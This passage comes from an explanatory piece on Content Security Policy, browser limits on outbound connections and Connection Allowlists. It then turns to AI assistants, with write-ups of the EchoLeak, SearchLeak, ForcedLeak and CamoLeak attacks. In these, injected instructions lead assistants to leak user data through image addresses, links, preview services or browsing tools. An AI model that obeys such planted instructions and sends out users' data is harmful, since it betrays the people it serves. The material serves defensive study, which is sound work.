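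The 92% figure overstates the problem, because browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` when the same directive contains a nonce. Since 92% and 20% add up to 112%, between 12% and 20% of the policies must contain both. That leaves about 72% to 80% that allow inline scripts, or slightly fewer if some policies without a nonce use hashes. The 2016 figure was 87.63%, though that survey counted distinct policies and the Web Almanac counts sites. There has probably been some improvement, but most script policies still wouldn't stop the newspaper's unescaped comment.

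Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* describes a newer crawl that covers more of the largest sites. On 13 June 2026, 170,057 of the 819,002 sites crawled, or 20.8%, sent a CSP. The keyword that allows inline scripts appeared in 46.8% of the policies, nonces in 24.7% and 'strict-dynamic' in 1.6%. The gap between this 46.8% and the Almanac's 92% doesn't show that sites have tightened their rules since 2025, because the 46.8% is a share of all policies, including those that don't restrict scripts.

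The two surveys differ even more on Trusted Types. Report URI found the directive that enforces it in 0.2% of policies. In the Web Almanac, 12.1% of the CSP headers on mobile pages are a single policy that contains this directive and has a reporting address linked to Android. The Almanac does not explain this. One company's header can distort a count of sites, much as the Alibaba shops would have distorted the 2016 survey if the researchers had not removed duplicates.

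Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to stress how many policies need attention. In its data, security features that hosting companies can switch on for their customers, such as encryption, have spread widely in ten years. Sites have been slower to stop allowing inline scripts, because someone first has to know every script on their pages.

### What strict policies have blocked

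All these surveys describe policies that sites wrote with varying skill and effort. Google's results show what CSP can do when a large security team deploys it carefully. The conference talk *CSP* (Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo, 2019) sorts XSS flaws by where the attacker's text ends up and lists what each type of nonce policy blocks.

| Where the attacker's text ends up | Nonces with 'strict-dynamic' | Nonces alone |
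|---|---|---|
| Page markup, including event handlers | Blocked | Blocked |
| A link whose address contains code | Blocked | Blocked |
| A function such as eval | Blocked, unless the policy permits eval | Blocked, unless the policy permits eval |
| The text or address of a script that trusted code creates | Not blocked | Blocked, unless that code adds the nonce |
| A template that a library such as AngularJS interprets | Not blocked | Not blocked |

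The newspaper's comment belongs in the first row. Nonces alone cover more cases, but they require every trusted script, including those from outside companies, to pass the nonce to any script it creates. Weichselbaum and Spagnuolo recommended 'strict-dynamic' as the practical compromise. Weichselbaum and colleagues reported that Google Photos, Cloud Console and other services, in addition to Google Maps Activities, had adopted this kind of policy with very little effort. The 2016 paper gives no count of the attacks these policies stopped, so these cases are evidence only about maintenance.

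According to the 2019 talk, outside researchers reported 11 XSS flaws on Google's most sensitive domains in 2018. Nine were on pages with a strict policy, which prevented exploitation of seven. A second policy with a host allowlist would have stopped the other two, so an allowlist can still be useful alongside a nonce. Across all sensitive domains, researchers reported 69 flaws. Twenty were on pages with a strict policy, which prevented exploitation of 12.

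These rates, 78% (7 of 9) and 60% (12 of 20), are far better than the surveys of ordinary sites would suggest. But the samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97% for the first and about 36% to 81% for the second. Google enforced nonce policies on 62% of its outgoing traffic at the time, but 49 of the 69 flaws were on pages without a strict policy, so CSP stopped only 12 of the 69, or 17%.

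These cases are flaws that researchers reported to Google, not attacks by criminals. Google determined whether its policy stopped the flaws from being exploited. A criminal might have spent longer looking for a way around the policy. On the other hand, some researchers may have found a flaw, seen the policy block it and never reported it, in which case the policy's true success rate would be higher.

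Sites could in principle count real attacks from the violation reports that browsers send, but the reports are hard to interpret. Browser extensions that add code to pages trigger the same reports as an attacker's script. Five of the developers whom Roth, Gröber and colleagues interviewed complained about such false alarms. In one case, a misconfigured policy produced hundreds of errors per page and overwhelmed the company's reporting server.

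Google's later results are more striking, but they concern Trusted Types. According to Report URI, XSS fell from 30% of Google's payments for reported flaws in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023. Over the last three years of that period, Google learned of no XSS flaws or attacks on services that had moved to Trusted Types. Trusted Types is part of CSP, so this is broadly a success for CSP, but it is little evidence of how many attacks nonces stopped. The share of payments also depends on how much Google paid for other kinds of flaws.

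Few organizations could copy what Google did. *Security Signals* (Spagnuolo, Dworken and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks the protections on more than 8,000 of the company's web services. It samples live traffic, identifies which code produced each page, and can file a bug with the responsible team when a protection disappears. The system helped Google bring Trusted Types to more than 600 services in two years. Google also controls the frameworks that many of its services use, whereas the developers in the interviews were limited to what their frameworks supported.

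*Dress Code* (2023), an account from outside Google, describes a nonce policy that blocked attacks on a known flaw for a time. A tester at the security company SensePost was hired to examine a web application that testers reviewed every year. The previous year's report described a stored XSS flaw, the same type as in the newspaper's comments. The tester found the flaw still there, but the attack failed because the site's policy allowed only scripts with a nonce to run. The tester then found many other places where the page accepted hostile markup, and the policy blocked scripts in all of them.

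The tester eventually got through a different way, by inserting code into text that one of the site's approved scripts passed to eval. The policy relied on scripts with a valid nonce running only the site's own code. A site can prevent this attack by rewriting the script to avoid eval and then forbidding eval in the policy.

The policy forced the tester to find a second, separate weakness, as defense in depth is supposed to do. But the original flaws remained, and the tester found a way to exploit some of them without injecting a script. The tester could add a fake login form to the page and send whatever a user typed into it to Google Analytics, which many sites' policies allow.

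## Keeping data inside a web page after a script has run

A page can leak data even when scripts are blocked. The SensePost tester's fake login form, for example, could send passwords to Google Analytics without any script. A browser can check each of the few points where code starts running, but a limit on leaks has to cover everything that produces network traffic, including images, fonts, forms, links, video calls and lookups of server names.

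Limits on outbound data can also help when script rules let malicious code run. Suppose intruders break into scripts.example, the outside company that supplies the newspaper's map code, and add a few lines that copy whatever subscribers type. The newspaper's page requests that file with a valid nonce on its tag, so the browser runs the altered code. A script rule would block the change only if the newspaper had listed the original file's hash. A rule about where the page may send data could still keep the copied text from reaching the intruders.

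### What CSP promised

CSP's inventors wanted it to keep data from leaking as well as block injected scripts. In 2010 Stamm and colleagues wrote that the information visitors gave a site would reach only that site and the hosts it had authorized. *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* (Van Acker, Hausknecht and Sabelfeld, 2016) documents a later dispute among specialists about whether this was still a goal. On a W3C mailing list in 2012, Adam Barth wrote that nobody would ever close every route and that "it's not even worth trying". Others, including an editor of the standard, thought CSP should at least cover the obvious routes. The standard mentioned exfiltration once, in a note on connect-src, without explaining what CSP did about it.

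This vagueness misled people who built on CSP, including the designers of COWL and SandPass, two research systems for running untrusted code that relied on CSP to keep that code from sending data out. Van Acker was also the lead author of the SandPass paper, so the 2016 study partly reports a flaw in its author's earlier design.

Most of CSP's later development concerned scripts, and the strict policy that Weichselbaum recommends does not limit where a page may send data.

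### Routes that CSP leaves open

Suppose the newspaper nevertheless limits every kind of request it can, and permits only its own server and a visitor analytics service. An attacker can open an account with that service, which thousands of other sites also use. A hostile script can then send a subscriber's details to that account for the attacker to read. Eric Yawei Chen, Sergey Gorbaty, Astha Singhal and Collin Jackson presented this problem, known as self-exfiltration, at the IEEE's *Web 2.0 Security & Privacy 2012* workshop. Van Acker and colleagues give visitor analytics as the typical case because so many sites permit it. The SensePost tester used the same gap in 2023.

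The allowlist relied on the false assumption that attackers cannot reach data sent to a permitted host. They can if the host accepts material from strangers and lets them collect it later. The newspaper is one such host, because a script could post a subscriber's details as a comment under an old article. A browser cannot distinguish that request from a legitimate one by its destination. The site itself has to fix most of the problem, for instance by removing outside services from the pages where people type passwords or card numbers.

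Van Acker and colleagues focused on connections that CSP did not govern. To save time, browsers prepare for a click before it happens by looking up the linked site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS) and sometimes fetching a file in advance. The lookup reaches the DNS server responsible for the site's name, so whoever runs that server learns which name the browser asked for. The name can carry a little data, even if the browser never contacts the site. CSP did not cover these lookups because its rules were about loading resources.

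The researchers tested twelve desktop and mobile browsers under the strictest policy available. Data could leak from all twelve, though from one only under certain conditions. They also visited 879,407 pages on the 10,000 most popular domains. Of the 31,364 pages with a CSP, 1,322 (about 4%) had a policy that would have stopped an ordinary request to an attacker's server. On 894 of those, automatic lookups were still on, because browsers enabled them by default on unencrypted pages and no developer had switched them off. That left 428 pages with a sound policy and no automatic lookups. Even on these, most browsers would perform a lookup that the page's markup requested.

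The researchers tested browsers from 2015, so their results for each browser are out of date. They suggested that default-src should cover prefetching, and that a site should be able to list the domain names a browser may look up in advance. They also described ways to leak data that they did not test. A script can send the browser to a new page with stolen data in the address, or it can signal through the timing of events. Web developers had asked for control over navigation, but a proposed CSP directive, navigate-to, never became part of the finished standard.

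*Scriptless Attacks* (Heiderich, Niemietz and colleagues, 2012) showed that an attacker could extract almost anything a page displayed without running a script, by combining style sheets with plain markup, images and font files. Style sheets can respond to what is on the page and make the browser load files. A nonce policy is weak here because it restricts only scripts. CSP's limits on images and fonts help if the developer has set them. Heiderich and colleagues considered CSP a small step in the right direction that gave only partial protection.

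### One list for every connection

Connection Allowlists are a newer browser feature that puts all of a page's outgoing connections under one list. Mike West of Google, who also edits the CSP standard, is the editor of the draft, *Connection Allowlists*. The site sends the list in a header of its own. Suppose the newspaper's subscription page needs to contact only the newspaper's server and pay.example, a company that handles card payments:

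```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://pay.example/*"); report-to=security
```

The term response-origin means the origin that delivered the page. Each entry in quotation marks is a pattern for a web address, which a developer can narrow to a single port or folder. The last part names the destination for violation reports, and the site defines that destination in a separate header.

The browser skips any entry it cannot read, which makes the list stricter. A mistake in the list's overall form, such as missing parentheses, is more dangerous because, under the draft, the browser then treats the page as having no list. Chrome's developer tools display such errors. The browser uses only the first list in the header, whereas with CSP it enforces every policy it receives.

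Before the browser opens a connection for the page, it compares the destination with the list, whether the request came from an image tag, a style sheet or a script. A name lookup has no full address to compare, so the browser checks only the host. It allows the lookup if any entry could permit a connection to that host, on any port or path.

Redirects are more awkward. If pay.example answers a request by sending the browser elsewhere, the newspaper approved the first address but pay.example chose the second. The draft has the browser refuse every redirect, even one to a listed destination. West expects this to be too strict for real sites and sets out three alternatives:

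- The browser could check each new address against the list, as it does for CSP, though this could let a page learn where another site redirects its visitors.
- Developers could mark particular entries as free to redirect anywhere.
- Developers could mark particular entries as free to redirect, but only to destinations on the list.

During Chrome's trial of the feature, Scott Helme of Report URI wrote that it blocked redirects unless the developer added a setting to allow them. After the release, Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* described the default as blocking redirects to unlisted destinations, a looser default than the draft's. The post calls this an advantage over connect-src, claiming that connect-src lets a permitted host redirect the browser anywhere. West's description of the first alternative shows that this claim is wrong.

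Video calls need another exception. WebRTC, the browser system behind them, finds the other party's address while connecting, so a developer can't write a pattern for that address in advance. According to Helme, Chrome blocks WebRTC on a page with a list unless the developer explicitly allows it. West's draft has only a placeholder on the subject.

A violation report gives the page, the blocked destination, the list of allowed destinations, and whether the browser was enforcing that list. As with CSP, developers can try a list in report-only mode first, and they need this step because legitimate services are easy to forget. Chrome's *FedCM* (2026), a notice to developers, warns that a strict list can stop people from signing in through an outside identity provider unless the site lists that provider.

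Ehsan Toreini (2026), who reviewed the proposal for the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, asked whether the reports could themselves leak data, since a blocked address may contain what a script was trying to send. West (2026) replied that an attacker would have to control the site's headers to choose where reports go, and that a protection delivered in a header cannot defend against someone with that control. This answers the concern about a malicious recipient, but a site that sends its reports to an outside company may still accidentally give that company a stolen card number.

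### A stolen card number

Suppose a hostile script is running on the subscription page and has read a subscriber's card number. The script adds an image to the page, using an image address on the attacker's server that includes the number. The browser finds that the server isn't on the list and refuses to connect, so the number stays on the subscriber's machine. The script then requests a font from the same server, and the browser refuses for the same reason. Finally, the script tries to send the browser tab to the attacker's site, with the number in the address. The browser also checks this navigation against the list and blocks it.

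The table compares this with a CSP whose default-src allows the same two places and that has no separate directives for images, fonts or background requests.

| What the script tries | CSP | Connection allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| Load an image from the attacker's server | Blocked | Blocked |
| Load a font from the attacker's server | Blocked | Blocked |
| Navigate to the attacker's site | Allowed | Blocked |
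| Look up a name under the attacker's domain | Allowed | Blocked |
| Post the number as a comment on the newspaper's site | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send the number to the attacker's own account at pay.example | Allowed | Allowed |

A careful CSP blocks the image and font requests just as well as the connection allowlist does, but its protection is easier to lose. If a developer later adds an img-src directive that permits images from anywhere, that directive replaces default-src for images, and an image request can then carry the number out. The connection allowlist has no separate image rule that a developer could loosen.

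Neither limit prevents self-exfiltration, in which a script sends data to a permitted destination that the attacker can also use. If the payment company gave each customer a separate folder, the newspaper could narrow its entry for pay.example to its own folder. If the company instead identifies customers by a code inside the request, no address pattern will distinguish the newspaper's account from the attacker's.

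### Why not extend CSP

West gives three reasons for a separate header. The most basic is that CSP sorts requests by type. Type matters when a site decides what to load, because a font can do less harm than a script. It does not matter for leaks, because a card number is as exposed in a font request as in a script request. Separate directives for each type therefore give developers more decisions to make and more places to leave a gap.

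West also finds CSP's way of describing hosts too crude. Developers end up sending very long headers, and newer address patterns can express the same thing more briefly and precisely.

The last reason is that CSP doesn't cover every connection. West gives DNS prefetching and WebRTC as examples, and says people have struggled to decide how several other features fit into CSP.

Adding one broad directive to CSP might have resolved the complaints about types and syntax. The incomplete coverage is harder to fix within CSP because it stems from the disagreement that Van Acker and colleagues described. While specialists could not agree that CSP was meant to stop leaks, designers of new browser features had no clear duty to make those features obey it. West wants the new header to have one stated purpose, so that anyone adding a way to open a connection knows that the header's list must govern it.

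### Limits the draft admits

The list applies to one page, but the browser's usual security boundary is the origin, and pages of the same origin can generally read and control each other. If the newspaper's subscription page has a strict list but its front page has none, a script on the subscription page may be able to open the front page in a new window and send the data from there. West says that listing the page's own origin is therefore not a complete solution. A developer can close this gap by putting the restricted page in a browser sandbox that gives it an origin no other page shares.

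Service workers, scripts that run in the background and handle requests for many pages of a site, raise a similar problem. A worker follows its own list of allowed destinations, and if that list is looser than the page's, a script may get the worker to make a request that the page could not. The worker's list is hard to keep strict because it must include every destination that any of its pages needs.

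Frames embedded in the page also have their own lists. In *Intent to Prototype*, Brandon Maslen of Microsoft proposes letting a page require everything it embeds to have a list. The browser would load embedded content only if it accepted the requirement, and any frames or workers inside it would inherit the restriction. Maslen argues that otherwise a page can hand data to a less restricted frame, which sends it on. The proposal had no release date when Maslen announced it.

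A list of allowed names also depends on each name resolving to the right server. An attacker who controls the DNS answers could direct pay.example to another machine. West advises developers to list only addresses that use encrypted connections, because the other machine would then need a valid certificate for pay.example before the browser would exchange data with it. The draft leaves open whether browsers should require this.

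The proposal does not cover messages that pages send to each other inside the browser, although West concedes that this may surprise developers. It also excludes side channels, which are indirect signals such as timing or the state of a shared cache. Toreini asked for some treatment of the more important side channels. West answered that a list of addresses is poorly suited to them and that restricting the proposal to network connections gives it a defensible boundary. This seems right for a first version, but a patient attacker with a running script can still get small amounts of data out.

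Nor does the list keep a script from running, so a site needs CSP's script rules as well.

### Release and browser support

In November 2025, West asked the W3C's reviewers to look at the design, and named Chrome as the project behind it and Google as its funder. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026), posted in March, announced an origin trial, in which sites can register to try an unfinished feature on real visitors. The first version would cover images and other loaded files, navigation, redirects and advance lookups, with WebRTC and some other connection types to follow. Chrome's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) scheduled the trial for Chrome versions 148 to 151 and advised sites to keep their existing protections in the meantime.

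Connection Allowlists shipped in Chrome 152 in August 2026. Chrome's release notes list it among the version's features, not its new trials. Microsoft's *Connection Allowlists* page shows that Edge, which is also built on Chromium, had its own trial, set to expire on 8 September 2026. The draft is still a community group proposal and is not on the W3C's standards track, though West has named the W3C's web security group as a likely home for it.

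Neither Mozilla nor Apple has publicly supported or opposed Connection Allowlists. West asked both for their positions in late 2025 and reported in February 2026 that neither had formally replied, though there had been productive conversations with people connected to both. Chromium's March notice listed both as "No signal". CentralCSP, a security vendor, still reported no sign of support from Firefox or Safari in *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser*, a page written around the end of the trial. Report URI predicted after the release that other browsers would follow soon, but it sells a service for the feature and cited no commitment from either company.

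Toreini also asked whether ordinary developers wanted this. West pointed to earlier interest after Magecart, a wave of attacks in which criminals planted card-stealing code in online shops. West said recent requests came mostly from people who need to run untrusted content generated by AI agents, a use that interested both Microsoft and Google. Chrome's announcement gives the example of a spreadsheet that runs code a model has written for the user. The site can put that code in a frame whose list permits no outside destinations, and Chrome will block any attempt to contact one. In Firefox or Safari, only CSP and the browser's older sandbox rules contain the same frame.

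## Limits on what an assistant's answer can load on screen

An assistant's answer can make the user's browser contact a stranger's server even if the answer contains no script. Most assistants write in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark headings, links and images. The chat window converts the Markdown into HTML. If the answer includes an image, the browser immediately requests it from whatever address the model wrote.

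Suppose the developers of the email assistant remove its ability to send mail, hoping to eliminate the last of Willison's three conditions for data theft. A stranger sends a message telling the agent to look up the user's account number and end its summary with an image whose address includes that number. When the summary appears, the browser requests the image from the stranger's server, which records the address and the account number in it. The user sees an ordinary summary, perhaps with a broken picture at the end. The agent can still send data out through the chat window, which its developers never listed among its tools.

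Microsoft (2025) describes images as one of several ways injected instructions can send data out. A link works the same way, except that the user has to click it. An agent with the right tools can also publish data directly, or signal it one bit at a time by calling or not calling a tool.

### Limits between the model and the browser

Developers can interrupt this process in several places, for example by deleting links from the answer before the user sees them. Products differ in which links they delete. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini, Google's assistant, removes links that the company's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious. *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, by the security company Checkmarx, argues that an attacker can get around this by registering a new domain, because Safe Browsing only catches sites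 already identified as malicious. Checkmarx told Google in October 2025 that a clicked link could still carry data out of Gemini. Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix.

Glean's workplace search software keeps a link if a trusted tool returned it, the user supplied it or it leads to a trusted domain. Checking where an address came from seems better suited to preventing data theft than using a list of known bad sites, because the model has usually just made up the address that contains the stolen data.

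The chat window can also clean the answer when converting it to HTML, for instance by removing images or showing their markup as plain text. Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses. This is escaping in the original sense, and it can work reliably here too because a program can tell whether the answer contains an image, even though it cannot tell whether the model has followed a stranger's instruction.

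A product that needs outside images can fetch them through a proxy, a server of its own that requests each image and passes it to the browser. The user's browser then never connects to the outside server directly. But the outside server still receives the image's address, so a proxy that accepts any address will deliver stolen data contained in it, just as the browser would.

The chat page can have a CSP with an img-src directive that lists the hosts allowed to supply images. Such directives are little help once a hostile script is running, but in a chat window the attacker often controls only the text the model writes, so img-src can be the main barrier. It does not restrict links that the user clicks.

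Microsoft counts these limits as deterministic. After Johann Rehberger reported that an image could leak data from one of its products, Microsoft blocked that route, then took similar steps against some links to untrusted sites. But vendors don't treat every leak as a flaw. Checkmarx reported that an image in Microsoft's Copilot Chat could leak a secret key from a programmer's working environment. Microsoft replied in November 2025 that this wasn't a vulnerability, because it required several non-default actions by the user, did not reproduce reliably and came with warnings.

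### Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files, calendars and chats. Security researchers found one way to extract data from it in 2025 and another in 2026. The CVE numbers below identify these flaws in a public catalog of vulnerabilities.

| | EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Aim Labs | Varonis Threat Labs |
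| How the instructions arrived | In an email from a stranger | In a link to Microsoft's own site |
| What the user had to do | Ask Copilot a question that led it to the email | Click the link |
| Limits that failed before the CSP | A filter on incoming text, and the removal of outside links and images | Cleaning of the answer |
| What the CSP blocked | Image requests to the attacker's server | Image requests to the attacker's server |
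| Approved service that passed the data on | Microsoft Teams | Bing image search |

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked. When the employee asked a question, Copilot retrieved the stranger's email along with internal documents that seemed relevant. Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions before they reached the model, but it missed these because they read as if they were written for the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI.

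Copilot also removed links and images with outside addresses from its answers. But Microsoft's filter recognized only the most common way to write a link in Markdown, and the chat window displayed other forms too, so Aim Labs could still put an image in an answer. The browser refused to contact the attacker's server because it wasn't on the CSP's list of approved image hosts.

The researchers then searched the list for a host that would contact the attacker's server for them through a server-side fetch, a request that a service's own servers make to an address supplied by someone else. SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, could make one, but only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service did not require an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams requested it from the attacker's server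 with the employee's data in the address.

CSP would have blocked a redirect from Teams to the attacker's server, because it applies to redirects too. But in a server-side fetch, the browser requests only the approved address, and CSP can't control what the approved server does after it receives the request. Copilot's list was safe only if every host on it returned its own images and contacted no other servers, and Teams didn't meet that condition.

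Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the discovery to January 2025 and Microsoft's full fix to May, a month before Aim Labs published. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to this case study, which relies on public information, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked form of link from outside content it reads. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. These changes make it harder for an attacker to get an image into the answer, but they don't affect what Teams would do with a request that got through.

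Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the later attack, which targeted the search page of Copilot's business edition. The link contained text for the search box, and Copilot followed that text as if the employee had typed it. Because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site, a filter that checked links by domain would have let it through.

Copilot's cleaning step wrapped the answer so that the browser would show any markup as plain text. But Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and the cleaning began only when the answer was complete. By then the browser had already requested the image. The cleaning worked on the finished answer, but Microsoft had wrongly assumed that the browser would load nothing until the answer had been cleaned.

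As in EchoLeak, the CSP would have blocked a request to the attacker's server, so the image request went to Bing, an approved host. Bing lets people search with a picture, and its servers fetch the picture from an address in the request. Varonis notes that the attack needed every step, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. It advises developers to clean answers when they are displayed and to treat any approved host that fetches addresses for its users as a possible leak.

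Microsoft again fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale because it needed a click. EchoLeak scored 9.3. The difference in score is a poor guide to the possible loss, because SearchLeak could reach whatever the employee could, including password-reset links and one-time login codes that were still valid.

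The image allowlist that Ravia published in 2025 had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a domain. One of these 11 covered SharePoint sites, which any Microsoft customer, including an attacker, can create, and another covered Bing. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 that when a flaw is reported, it also looks for variants. Varonis got data out through Bing a year after EchoLeak became public, so the earlier review evidently missed at least one approved host that would fetch a URL for an outsider.

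Reddy and Gujral recommend that a chat page load images only from the company's own hosts, and that its list of allowed hosts have no entries covering whole domains. Shorter lists are easier to check, but ownership is the wrong test, since Microsoft owns both Teams and Bing. Before approving a host, a developer needs to know whether it will contact an outside address on request and whether strangers can collect what other people send to it.

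### ForcedLeak and CamoLeak

Noma Security found ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. According to The Hacker News (2025), which quotes Noma's report, an attacker could put instructions in a web form for sales inquiries. When an employee asked the agent to process the inquiry, the agent followed the instructions and placed customer data in an image address. Salesforce's CSP still allowed images from a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. Noma reported the flaw in July 2025, and Salesforce took back the domain. By September, Salesforce had also begun checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted ones.

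Recovering the domain fixed only one entry, while checking the agents' output added a second limit that doesn't depend on the browser. Salesforce has since gone further with a newer product, Coworker, which removes addresses unless an administrator has marked them as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. The instructions use Google's document host as an example. Strangers can keep files there too, so an administrator who adds it is trusting their files as well as the company's own.

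Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers programmers' questions about code. Instructions hidden in a proposed code change could make the assistant read a programmer's private projects, and in one test it revealed the description of an unpatched security flaw. GitHub's CSP allowed images only from GitHub's own hosts, including a proxy for outside pictures. Teams and Bing would fetch any address a stranger supplied, but this proxy fetched only image addresses that GitHub had signed in advance, so the model couldn't write stolen text into a new one. But an attacker could collect signed addresses beforehand, and the model could then leak the text through its choice of images to display. GitHub had assumed that an address fixed in advance couldn't reveal what the assistant read later. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images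 in Copilot Chat.

CamoLeak also casts doubt on one of Reddy and Gujral's recommendations. They rated a signed image proxy as enough to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments, and GitHub's proxy already required signatures. Their version would also make each signature expire, which would give an attacker less time to use the addresses, but the model could still choose among those that remained valid.

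### What the older allowlists had already shown

Teams and Bing caused the same kind of problem as the weather service on the newspaper's allowlist. All three were legitimate services, but whoever wrote the request could choose which function would run (the weather service) or which server to contact (Teams and Bing). The 2016 survey had documented the general problem nine years before EchoLeak. ForcedLeak involved the same failure that Roth, Barron and colleagues found in web policies that listed expired domains.

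The closest parallel to CamoLeak is the use of hashes in Content Security Policy, which fix the text of an approved script but don't control when it runs. GitHub's signatures likewise fixed the text of each address but didn't control which addresses the model would use or in what order.

Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak and that more attacks of this kind would follow. Aim Labs' parent company sold protection against such attacks, so it stood to gain from the prediction, but SearchLeak later confirmed it.

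Makers of AI assistants have some advantages over the newspaper. Microsoft owns Copilot, Teams and Bing and can repair any of them, while the newspaper cannot change how the weather service works. Assistants also need outside images much less than commercial websites need outside scripts. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat within a few months of the discovery, while Airbnb's script list took years. GitHub's repair also looks the most durable of the four because it leaves no list of image hosts to maintain.

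None of the four accounts reports that criminals used these flaws. According to SC Media, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. The Next Web says Microsoft also found no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak. The published accounts of ForcedLeak and CamoLeak describe only researchers' demonstrations. Customers would have had trouble checking for themselves, because in both Copilot attacks the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft's hosts, so the theft would have looked much like normal traffic on the company's network. Microsoft could check more easily because its servers made the requests to outside hosts.

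### Interactive panels in the chat window

Chat windows can now display interactive panels, such as a map or a booking form, as well as text and images. Tools can show these panels through MCP Apps, an extension of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A panel is a web page that can run scripts, so limits on images alone aren't enough.

Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* says that each panel runs in a sandboxed frame and that its developer must declare every origin it needs. One list covers the panel's background connections, and another covers the scripts, style sheets, images and fonts it loads. Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* describes two more lists, one for embedded frames and one for the base addresses a page may use. The chat application turns these lists into a CSP for the frame.

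Suppose a tool shows restaurants on a map in a panel, and its developer has declared the map company's server as the only one the panel may contact. One restaurant's owner has put a script in its description, and the panel fails to escape it. Even if the script runs, the CSP blocks its background requests to the owner's server. As on other pages with a CSP, the script may still be able to send data through an allowed server, in this case the map company's, if the owner has an account there.

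OpenAI's Apps SDK, a kit for building panels in ChatGPT, has similar lists for connections, loaded resources, embedded frames and redirects, according to reference documentation quoted in a reply to *Verifying URLs used in apps*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The developer who started the thread had complained that ChatGPT showed a warning whenever a user followed a link from the panel to the developer's site. The reply suggested using the redirect list to solve this. The warning gives users a chance to notice a suspicious address, but developers have an obvious reason to want it removed.

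In *Trouble with CSP after publishing dev app*, another developer on the forum, rlittl, found that the browser was blocking part of a newly published panel. Someone replied that OpenAI requires developers to declare their domains before distributing a panel widely, and that the sandbox blocks all other domains. The error message shows that the policy in force allowed inline scripts, eval and public code libraries that anyone can upload to. On the newspaper's site, that policy would have given almost no protection against XSS. The consequences are smaller in a panel, because the sandboxed frame separates the panel's scripts from the rest of the chat page.

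These lists don't protect users from a dishonest developer, who can declare their own server. The chat application enforces whatever the developer declares, so somebody still has to decide whether the declared destinations are reasonable and whether the tool should receive the user's data at all.

### Requests from outside the chat page

Many people use assistants through messaging apps, which often preview a link by showing the page's title and a picture below it. To make the preview, the messaging company's servers fetch the page soon after someone posts the link. In some apps, the sender's or recipient's device fetches the page instead.

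Suppose the user talks to the email assistant through a messaging app that previews links, and an injected instruction makes the assistant put the account number in a link to a stranger's server. The app's preview request can deliver the number to that server before the user has read the message, whereas an ordinary chat page would send it only if the user clicked the link.

A strict CSP on the assistant's own chat page doesn't block link previews in a messaging app, because the request comes from the messaging company's server, which doesn't apply the page's CSP. The Teams service in EchoLeak was also built for previews, according to Reddy and Gujral. In that attack, the browser had to reach the preview service through an image, whereas a messaging app may request previews for every link automatically.

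The developer therefore has to handle the link before the message leaves the assistant. Some messaging services let a program turn off previews for the messages it posts. The assistant's software can also remove any address that did not come from the user or a trusted tool, as Glean's does. This filter must check for plain addresses as well as Markdown links, because many messaging apps turn any address into a link.

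An assistant's own tools can also leak data. The security company Tenable found that Gemini's chat window no longer displayed images and links in the way that had once made data theft easy. But it also found that an injected instruction could have made Gemini's browsing tool fetch an address containing the user's data. The tool sent the request itself, so the data would have leaked even if the chat window had displayed nothing.

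## Checks on the addresses an agent may fetch

An agent's browsing tool usually runs on the vendor's servers, where the chat page's CSP has no effect, so the vendor must check each address before the tool requests it.

A web address identifies a server and what to request from it. The address of a search results page, for example, usually includes the words the user typed, because the server needs them to build the page. Servers commonly log the addresses they receive. If an agent fetches an address with a user's order number added to the end, the server receives the number even if it has no page there and returns an error. The server's name can also carry data, through a DNS lookup, and ChatGPT's code runner once leaked data this way.

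The email assistant can therefore send data out by requesting a web page, even if it cannot send mail. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the request can happen in the background, so the user may never notice.

### Why a list of trusted sites is a poor test

The obvious check is to let the agent open only well-known websites. OpenAI considered this and gives two reasons for wanting something better.

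Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so an address on a trusted site can still lead to the attacker's server. A check that looks only at the site named in the original address lets the request through. A developer could also check the destination of every redirect, as browsers do for CSP.

That repair doesn't address OpenAI's other reason, which is that people use far more of the web than any list can cover. A strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them without thinking.

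An agent that researches whatever its user asks about would need an allowlist with thousands of entries. A longer list is more likely to contain a site that attackers can use, as CSP's script allowlists showed. A short list still suits an agent with one narrow job, such as answering questions from a company's own manuals.

### OpenAI's index of public addresses

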